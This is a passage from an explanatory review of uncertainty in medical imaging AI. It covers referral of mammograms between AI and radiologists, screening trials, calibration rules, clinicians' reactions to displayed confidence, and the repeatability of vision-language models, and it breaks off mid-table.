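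gain = (1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients with this score whom the doctor clears) − λ × (share of ill patients with this score whom the doctor misses)

Suppose 2% of all healthy patients score around 0.6 and are cleared by the doctor, while 1% of all ill patients score around 0.6 and are missed by the doctor. With equal weights, the gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 percentage points, so CoDoC passes these cases to the doctor. At scores where the AI would clear the patient, the gain comes from the ill patients the doctor catches, and the loss from the healthy patients the doctor flags.

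When the past cases include few cancers, many pairs of cut-offs fit them equally well, and some of those pairs will do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. On large datasets it gave almost the same results as the cut-off search used in decision referral, but it did better on a small American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

The main test used stored mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. This count includes cancers the radiologists missed at screening, so the sensitivities are lower than in the German study.

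| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In both CoDoC rows, the cases CoDoC does not decide go to the usual double reading. The version that favours specificity is more convincing because it did at least as well as double reading on both measures and reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. It also lowered false alarms from 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women, a drop of about a fifth, although the paper's abstract gives 25%.

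The other version caught about 14 more cancers but raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues still describe its specificity as non-inferior, because they allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points. That margin is very wide for screening, because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

In a second test, on chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh, five commercial AI systems helped decide who should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Compared with using the AI alone, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems, but it did not improve the two most accurate ones. The researchers then trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it divide the scores into as many as ten ranges. Even then, it barely improved those two systems. A rule based only on the AI's score cannot help when the AI is at least as good as the doctor at nearly every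 score.

These results, like those from the first tests of decision referral, come from stored cases that radiologists had read without AI, so they don't show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases the AI had passed on. Google funded the CoDoC study and employed most of the researchers.

### Decision referral in routine German screening

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites that used Vara's product. The AI tagged examinations as normal or raised a safety-net warning, but it never decided alone. Radiologists could read every mammogram, and they saw a warning only after judging an examination normal.

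Radiologists in the study chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the results depend heavily on statistical adjustment and are weaker evidence than those of a randomised trial of the same size. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without it, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4.

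The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every warning, but in practice they saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077, slightly under half. The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group.

The AI tagged 57% of all examinations as normal. Among these, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in the group read without AI (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made radiologists less watchful, but the numbers are small and the two groups of examinations differed. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher with AI if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. That calculation counts only cancers found at screening, so it omits any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

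### The Swedish randomised trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with AI or to standard double reading. The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also display marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

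The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

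| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and had almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

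The trial is good evidence that the score ranks women well. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, counted the cancers found at each level of the score among the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
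| 10, outside the top 1% | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| 10, in the top 1% | 490 | 136 | 278 |

The 1.2% of examinations with the highest scores contained more than half of the cancers. Radiologists in the trial knew the scores and looked harder at mammograms with high ones, which may explain part of this pattern.

The trial provides much less evidence about whether the score is calibrated to the probability of cancer. Lång and colleagues call the score calibrated in the sense that each of its ten levels should hold about a tenth of examinations. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* explains that the developers set the levels for an earlier version of Transpara using only normal mammograms. A score of 8 out of 10 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of cancer, and radiologists found only one cancer in every 212 examinations with a score of 8 or 9. The levels were not exactly equal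 in size in the trial, where 7.2% of examinations had a score of 10.

A screening programme could use observed cancer rates to turn each score into a probability, but the rates in the table are too low for this because they leave out interval cancers. At the trial's overall rate, about 62 of these 39,996 women would have had an interval cancer. If a third of them had scores of 1 to 7, the true cancer rate in that group would be more than four times the rate shown. A share of one third is plausible, since Lång and colleagues cite earlier work with the same version of the AI in which only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10.

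The trial also did not test uncertainty about individual cases. A score of 5 can come from a clear image with a mildly suspicious spot or from a dense breast in which the AI can detect very little, and only one radiologist would read either. Because the trial compared two complete ways of working, it cannot separate the effect of sorting cases by score from the effect of showing radiologists the marks or the score.

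### Telling radiologists when to trust the score

A research team that includes Manisha Bahl, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, has added such case-by-case information and presented its work at the Radiological Society of North America's conference, which ended on December 3, 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that puts each mammogram in one of three zones: a reliable positive prediction, a reliable negative prediction, or an uncertain prediction, for which radiologists should use their own judgment. The zones resemble those of decision referral, but here the radiologist reads every case.

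| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With AI and the three zones | 95.0% | 94.6% |

The negative predictive value is the share of "no cancer" results that are correct. The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%. Specificity, overall AUC and the share of positive results that were correct did not differ significantly.

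The gain in sensitivity is very large, but the test cases cannot have resembled ordinary screening. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist who misses 38% of cancers is still right in more than 99% of "no cancer" verdicts. For only 66.4% of those verdicts to be right, a large share of the test cases, perhaps about half, must have been cancers. Radiologists may read differently when cancer is that common, and the benefit could be much smaller in a real programme. Hall does not give the number of readers or cases. Bahl called for larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations.

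### What rules and reporting guidelines ask for

Products on the market show scores that look like probabilities. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* describes Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which gives each breast a malignancy score from 0 to 100% and has US clearance and the European CE mark. In the Swedish trial, the cancer rate was about 28% among the 1.2% of women with the highest scores and 0.1% among the 92% with scores of 1 to 9. A calibrated percentage would therefore be below 1% for most women screened.

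European law sets general duties that apply to such scores. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires diagnostic devices to be sufficiently accurate and precise for their purpose, and software to be repeatable and reliable. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic AI. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which manufacturers must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics they used. Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret the output. Neither article mentions calibration, so a manufacturer could arguably satisfy them by reporting only sensitivity and specificity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

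The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but the draft recommends that companies report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by relevant patient groups. These intervals do not measure the uncertainty of an individual patient's result.

Guidelines for research papers are more specific. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, lists calibration among the aspects of performance to assess. The 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, includes performance measures and their statistical uncertainty among the items to report. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which typically report sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold.

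A 2019 review by Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues found that 56 of 71 studies (79%) comparing machine learning with logistic regression for clinical prediction did not address calibration. Most of the models in those studies used patient records rather than images, and the review predates all three guidelines. Godau and colleagues found a similar gap in image analysis.

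## What doctors do when they are shown uncertainty, tested up to 2026

In most hospitals a doctor makes the final diagnosis, so an AI reader's effect on patients depends on how doctors react to its answers. They can trust it too readily and follow wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias, or they can reject correct advice. Developers display uncertainty hoping to reduce both errors, because a doctor who knows which answers are doubtful can check those closely and accept the others.

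Some experiments ask the doctor for a diagnosis, reveal the AI's answer and then ask for a final decision. This gives two rates:

accepting right advice = (times the doctor switched to the AI's right answer) / (times the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right)

resisting wrong advice = (times the doctor kept a right answer) / (times the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong)

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists accepted right advice in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where their first answer was wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 487 of the 569 (86%) where it was right. Rejecting right advice therefore left 1,245 mistakes uncorrected, while accepting wrong advice replaced a right answer only 82 times.

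### Forms of display

Researchers have tried or proposed five main ways to show uncertainty:

- **A percentage**, such as "malignant, 87%". Doctors can easily read it as a probability even if nobody has calibrated it.
- **A category**, such as high or low confidence. It is quick to read, but someone has to choose the cut-offs.
- **A map over the image**, which colours the places where the software is unsure. It resembles a heatmap of the regions that influenced the answer, but such a heatmap doesn't show uncertainty.
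- **A set of possible diagnoses**, usually from conformal prediction.
- **The system's record on similar cases**, such as "right on 82% of cases like this one".

### Wrong advice on mammograms

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed how strong automation bias can be. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings from a supposed AI system, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

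A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham used real mistakes made by a commercial AI product and tracked readers' eye movements. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each a score out of 100.

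For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The software displayed marks and scores only for areas that scored at least 10, so cancers that scored lower were left unmarked. Readers therefore could not tell a confident negative result from an uncertain one.

Eye movements changed much less. In cases with these cancers, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with AI. These small changes suggest that readers often looked at the cancer and dismissed it, although averages over a whole case could hide a larger change at the cancer itself.

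In the 14 false-alarm cases, by contrast, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, even though the AI had marked healthy tissue. On one normal mammogram, the marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. Median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

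The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, probably far more misses than readers would meet in practice. Every reader worked without AI first. No reader saw the marks without their scores, so the study cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks.

### Confidence shown to pathologists and radiologists

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight French pathologists to classify 115 biopsies from the larynx as normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (precancerous change), or invasive cancer. Each pathologist read every slide with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI display showed a diagnosis, a confidence percentage, a label of high or low confidence, and a heatmap of the regions the diagnosis was based on.

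The confidence percentage on the screen was the difference between the model's two highest probabilities. If the model gave one diagnosis a probability of 55% and another 45%, the screen would show a confidence of 10%. Pathologists who read that as the probability that the first diagnosis was right would have been misled.

Overall, the pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8% with the AI's help, so they missed about 35 cancers in 312 readings instead of about 54. Agreement between pairs of pathologists also rose, from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.74.

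The pathologists still missed some cancers, both when the model was wrong and when it was right. The model misread six of the 39 cancers, all with low confidence. The eight pathologists made 48 readings of these six slides and missed the cancer in 19. On four of the slides, some pathologists had recognised the cancer when they read without AI. The less experienced pathologists tended to make the more serious mistakes, accepting the AI's answer of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. In another 15 misses, the model had correctly identified the cancer, 12 times with high confidence, but the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia.

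The low-confidence label may have prevented some bad decisions, but it did not prevent all of them. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues compared the full display with no AI, so they could not measure how many of the 29 correct decisions were due to the label.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) examines how displaying an AI's confidence affects breast cancer diagnosis, using an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the displayed confidence was low, participants agreed with the AI less often and took longer. High confidence did not significantly increase agreement, and accuracy was slightly lower. Low confidence therefore seems to influence people more than high confidence.

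In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. They were right on 89% of readings when the advice was right and 25% when it was wrong. The displayed confidence score varied at random from 65% to 94%, so it could not help them spot the wrong advice. The score had no detectable effect on how useful they found the advice or how sure they felt.

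The most direct comparison for radiologists is the test of the three-zone mammography display, because it compared standard AI scores with AI that included guidance on when to trust it. The sensitivities that Hall reports could come from as few as 60 readings of cancers in each condition (37 correct without AI, 44 with the scores and 57 with the zones). If the test was that small, the true benefit is very uncertain.

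### The experiment with 272 participants

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, argues that doctors should see how a system has performed on cases like the current one. Wang reports that in an experiment with 272 people, stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its record on similar cases did. Wang describes this record as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

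None of the 272 participants took part as a doctor, and the task was not medical. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), which Wang co-wrote, describes the original experiment. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Participants used facts such as age, education and job to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 people and learned after each guess whether they were right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

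The researchers produced the record on similar cases by training a decision tree, a simple model, to group people by whether the AI tended to be right or wrong about them. Participants saw the share of correct predictions in the relevant group.

| What participants saw | Average share of right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, plus "80% accurate overall" | 79.6% |
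| Prediction, plus its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, plus the AI's record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI, whose members the researchers recruited separately rather than assigning at random. The best group averaged just one more correct decision than the AI would have made alone.

The plain confidence score did at least as well as the record on similar cases, though Wang's summary doesn't mention this. The researchers also chose cases where both numbers were above 80% or both were below it. The experiment therefore compared two ways of presenting much the same information, and cannot show that one is a better guide to errors.

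The data also don't support the claim about confident errors if the comparison is with the prediction alone. Behzad and colleagues fitted formulas for how often participants followed the AI. For a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right, the formulas imply these rates:

| | Prediction only | With confidence | With record on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 93% | 97% | 97% |
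| AI wrong, displayed number low | 61% | 49% | 47% |
| AI wrong, displayed number high | 85% | 94% | 91% |

Both displays helped people reject wrong advice given with low confidence but made them more likely to follow wrong advice given with high confidence. The record on similar cases did slightly less harm than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from people accepting right advice more often. Over 40 cases, including four low-confidence errors and four high-confidence ones, the confidence display adds about one right decision this way and about a tenth of one by helping people reject wrong advice.

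### Uncertain outlines of brain tumours

Sometimes doctors have already diagnosed a tumour and want to know whether it has grown. Meningiomas, the most common tumours that start inside the skull, can grow slowly and irregularly, so width measurements can miss changes in volume. Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, built software that outlines a meningioma in three dimensions on MRI, maps the uncertain areas and gives a range for the tumour's volume.

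The software uses an ensemble of evidential networks, which estimate the evidence for and against tumour at each point in the scan, much as the 2019 chest X-ray system did for each finding. The researchers compared ensembles that used one network design with ensembles that combined several designs.

They trained the networks on 1,655 scans from 788 patients and tested them on 68 scans from another 43. Accuracy was measured with the Dice score:

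Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of AI outline + volume of expert outline)

The median score was 0.93 in the main test and 0.92 for 353 patients from outside the hospital. Two outlines that each contain 10 ml would score 0.93 if they shared 9.3 ml.

The researchers checked the uncertainty in two ways. First, they compared the maps with regions that neuroradiologists marked as ambiguous, and the two aligned. However, the software could still be wrong in places that look clear to everyone. Second, they found that the volume ranges were well calibrated, so a 90% range, for example, should contain the reference volume in about 90% of scans. This is closer to a test of error, although a volume can be right even if the outline includes some healthy tissue and leaves out an equal amount of tumour.

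The neuroradiologists helped check the maps, but the study did not test whether seeing a map or a range changed anyone's decisions. In UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis*, senior researcher Andreas Rauschecker calls for data from several centres and outlines from several experts to compare the model's uncertainty with human disagreement. UCSF has given a limited group of radiologists a version of the tool with confidence intervals. The intervals could plausibly help them avoid mistaking measurement error for growth. For instance, a tumour might measure 10 ml one year and 10.5 ml the next, with an uncertainty of 1 ml each time.

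Uncertainty maps are less suited to showing doubt about whether a tumour is there at all. *Beyond Boundary Noise* (Ma, 2026) tested them on lung nodules in CT scans, using four network designs with dropout and ensembles. The maps picked up blurred borders and small differences in how experts drew the outline, but they were poor at identifying cases in which experts disagreed about whether there was a nodule. A small extra model trained on expert disagreement did much better using the same network's features. A doctor who sees a thin band of uncertainty around a spot may therefore wrongly conclude that a nodule is certainly there.

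### Showing the score or using it to sort cases

A hospital can also hide the uncertainty score from doctors and use it to decide who reads a case, as in the Dutch mammogram simulation that RSNA described. A hidden score cannot influence the doctor, and it does not need to be calibrated. However, if the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about, nobody can catch the errors it makes in them. Showing the score keeps a doctor involved, and that doctor may know the patient's history or have earlier images.

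Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, compared showing radiologists an AI risk score with using fixed rules to combine the AI's verdict and the radiologist's. Four junior radiologists in Iran each read 300 examinations, a fifth of them with cancer. They gave a verdict on each, then saw the AI's marks and a risk score from 0 to 100, and could change their verdict.

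| Who decides | Diagnostic AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without AI | 0.830 | 54.8% |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's marks and score | 0.840 | 59.0% |
| AI decides if the radiologist is unsure | 0.843 | 70.5% |
| The more suspicious verdict usually counts | 0.884 | 83.9% |

Showing radiologists the score had the smallest effect. The AI alone had an AUROC of at least 0.859, so the radiologists would have done better if they had relied on it more. But the rule with the highest sensitivity also raised the recall rate from 18.9% to 25.8%. The recall rate fell to 15.9% when the AI decided the cases on which the radiologist was unsure. The abstract gives a specificity of 91.1% for the rule with the highest sensitivity, but the discussion gives that figure for the rule that let the AI decide unsure cases, which fits the recall rates better.

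These results favour fixed rules over a displayed risk score. They are weaker evidence about displayed uncertainty, because "unsure" here refers to the radiologist's own doubt and the screen did not show how reliable the AI's score was. The rules were also calculated afterwards from four people's readings.

Whether a confidence display reduces reliance on wrong advice depends on the share of the AI's errors that have low confidence. In the income experiment, the display made people about 12 percentage points less likely to follow a low-confidence error and 9 points more likely to follow a high-confidence one. These effects cancel out when about 43% of errors have low confidence. In the larynx study, all six missed cancers had low confidence, so a display had a good chance of helping. In the early test on retinal photographs, only about 38% of errors were among the most uncertain fifth of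 cases. Doctors may react differently from the people in the income experiment, but a hospital can count its own system's high-confidence errors before deciding what to display.

Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a skin disease study in which people deferred to the AI more when they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. Recording a verdict first, as radiologists did in Iran, gives some protection against this but adds a step for every patient.

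### When other people stand in for doctors

Much of the evidence for particular displays comes from studies of people without medical training, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), showing uncertainty improved accuracy slightly compared with showing the prediction alone, but the tasks included judging credit risk and census data. The evidence for showing a record on similar cases comes from the income experiment. None of the reader experiments above tested showing a set of possible diagnoses.

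Lay people and doctors can react to AI advice in opposite ways. In the skin disease study, people without medical training often followed wrong advice, especially when a language model explained it. Primary care clinicians tended to catch the mistakes and did best with a prediction and no explanation. The comparison is imperfect because lay participants judged whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. The dermatologists who accepted only 10% of correct advice were also less willing to follow an AI than members of the public had been in an earlier experiment on dating works of art. A display that makes lay people more cautious could therefore make doctors reject even more good advice.

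Researchers can recruit specialists in large numbers. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) draws on 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients with and without AI predictions.

Measured reliance on wrong advice also depends on which diagnosis the study treats as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), adolescents read medical images with an AI assistant, and the researchers scored their answers against both the original public labels and a consensus of radiologists. The two references led to different conclusions. If an AI has learned a mistake from public labels and the study treats those labels as the truth, a reader who copies the mistake is scored as correct, and one who rightly overrules the AI is scored as rejecting good advice.

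## Asking a vision-language model the same question again, from 2023

An ordinary image classifier gives the same score each time it processes the same file, unless its developers leave dropout switched on. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, often answer the same input differently. These models became widely available in 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload images. A doctor who asks an unchanged model the same question about the same X-ray twice may get two different diagnoses.

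### Why the answer changes

A vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. As in temperature scaling, the software divides these logits by a temperature and turns them into probabilities with softmax. It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the temperature controls how much chance affects the text. Suppose the next token decides the diagnosis, and at a temperature of 1 "benign" has a probability of 0.60 and "malignant" 0.40. Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time. At a temperature of 0.3, the probabilities become 0.79 and 0.21, and two runs disagree 33% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, "benign".

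In practice, a temperature of zero removes much of the variation but not all. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which a language model compares two radiology reports and counts the differences that matter to patients. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) gives results for five runs of this program on 50 pairs. Only 10% of pairs got the same score every time with the default settings, compared with 82% at a temperature of zero.

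Rounding may explain some of the rest. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 1000 gives 1001. Data centres process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then change. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which accuracy varied between runs despite settings meant to make the answers identical, and a 2025 study that traced part of this variation to rounding under changing batch sizes.

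Many recent models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer. According to *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), the software samples this reasoning at random, so the answer can change even at a temperature of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 43 home videos of children in each of five runs, and its accuracy differed by 7 percentage points, or three videos, between the best run and the worst. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 16% and 37% of the videos got different labels across repeated runs, depending on the set-up.

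Finally, the model itself may change. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, tested chatbots through their public websites, where a company can replace the model, change its sampling settings or give different users different versions without telling them. If an answer changes after an update, that is strictly a failure of reproducibility rather than repeatability, because a condition has changed, but the user usually cannot tell which of the two has occurred.

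### Asking again and asking differently

A repeatability test uses the same wording each time. Rewording the question tests reproducibility, and a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) shows this with eye charts, asking models to name the direction of the symbols. For every chart, Claude's most common answer was the same under two wordings. But when two people gave Claude's "thinking" mode the same charts with the same wording, their results matched on only 60% of them.

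Sensitivity to wording differs greatly between models. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), agreement between answers to differently worded prompts (kappa) was 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.95 for GPT-5. In a separate test with a different set-up, it was 0.39 for LLaVA 1.5 and 0.05 for Janus-Pro, two weaker open models.

Asking a model to describe a chest X-ray, instead of asking yes or no about each finding, is a larger change. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) found that LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, reported none of the findings in 60,070 judgments when it wrote descriptions, and all of them when it answered yes or no. Its answers would look perfectly repeatable in either format, even though they carried no information about the image.

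When a study compares two wordings of a question, some of the differences in the answers come from ordinary variation between runs. If 10% of answers change when the wording stays the same, a 12% change after rewording is little evidence that the wording had an effect. Studies of wording therefore need to run each prompt more than once.

### Measuring agreement across three runs

The simplest measure is the share of cases with the same answer in every run. It falls as the number of runs grows, so a figure from three runs is not comparable with one from five. Pairwise agreement, the chance that two runs give the same answer on a case, avoids this problem. Kappa also subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

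κ = (pairwise agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example below, a model reads two sets of ten X-rays three times each and answers "fracture" or "no fracture".

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| "Fracture" in all three runs | 4 films | 8 films |
| "Fracture" in two runs | 1 film | 2 films |
| "Fracture" in one run | 1 film | 0 films |
| "No fracture" in all three runs | 4 films | 0 films |
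| Same answer in every run | 80% | 80% |
| Pairwise agreement | 87% | 87% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.73 | −0.07 |

The answers are equally stable in both sets. But 28 of the 30 answers in set B are "fracture", so two runs would agree 88% of the time even if the model assigned those answers at random, and kappa falls below zero. Researchers call this the kappa paradox. It also occurs in real data. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, GPT-4's output received the same rating in all three runs for 84.2% of structured reports, but kappa was −0.005.

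For grades and numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients. This measure also depends on the cases. If scores change by about five points between runs, the correlation will be high for patients whose scores range from 0 to 100 and low for patients who all score near 50. *Prompt Configurations for Multimodal Large Language Models in Diagnosing and Staging Osteonecrosis* reports the intraclass correlation between two runs that graded hip damage on X-rays and MRI scans. The average was 0.51 with one form of input and 0.97 with another, so repeatability depends on the whole set-up, not just the model.

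### Tests of recent models

*AI-Based Spatial Burn Assessment with MLLMs* reports results for three models from 2026. Each model had to name the burned part of the body in 153 cases, five times per case. The input was a photograph, a mask showing only the shape of the burn, or both. The table gives the share of cases with the same answer in all five runs.

| Model | Photograph | Mask only | Both |
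|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 9.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 19.6% | 94.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 77.8% | 99.3% |

Answers were very stable when the photograph showed the body part and much less stable when the model had to identify it from the mask. Fable 5 still gave consistent answers for most masks, but its most common answers for each mask were no more accurate overall than naming one body part every time. Gemini answered "trunk" for all 153 masks in one of its five runs.

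GPT-5.6 Sol was less stable on harder clinical questions. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs on two sets of questions, in which the model either searched for the relevant patient data itself or received a prepared selection. The standard deviation of the overall score was at most 0.4 points. Between 71% and 85% of questions got the same score in every run, but only 30% to 75% got the same answer, because many answers changed without changing the score, for instance from one wrong answer to another.

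Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, gave five chatbots X-rays from 50 patients with a broken wrist and ran each chatbot five times.

| Model | Fractures found, average | Lowest and highest run | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 98%, 100% | About 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.2% | 92%, 96% | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 72.0% | 64%, 76% | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 46.0% | 30%, 74% | 0.12 |
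| Grok 4.1 | 39.6% | 32%, 52% | 0.13 |

Gemini missed one fracture in one run and was otherwise perfectly consistent, so its kappa is another case of the paradox. But the test included no healthy wrists, so a program that always answered "fracture" would have scored higher than every model.

ERNIE's results ranged from 30% to 74% over five runs, so a single test could have given either figure. This gap of 44 percentage points is too large to explain by chance acting independently on each film. With an average of 46% on 50 films, chance of that kind would typically produce a gap of about 16 points. Something probably affected whole runs, as seems to have happened when Gemini answered "trunk" for every burn.

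A model could answer consistently and still often be wrong. When asked whether the fracture extended into the joint, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa in the study, 0.78, but was right only 52.4% of the time. Giving the more common answer for every patient would have been right 62% of the time. In *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were more accurate than their predecessors on 106 image questions, but not always more consistent.

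### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiology's Last Exam is a set of deliberately difficult cases compiled at Ashoka University in India. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the 2026 edition, which has 200 cases and focuses on whether models leave a diagnosis to a human when they should. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, nearly matched the radiologists' accuracy.

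Results from repeated runs are available for the first edition of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from September 2025, which has 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. An exact diagnosis earns one point and a partly correct one earns half a point. In a November 2025 update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 29.5, 26 and 30 points in three runs, which they call stable. But the scores on at least four cases must have changed between the second and third runs, and other changes may have cancelled out.

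The original test compared five models that have since been replaced by newer versions. Radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%.

| Model | Score | Mean kappa between runs |
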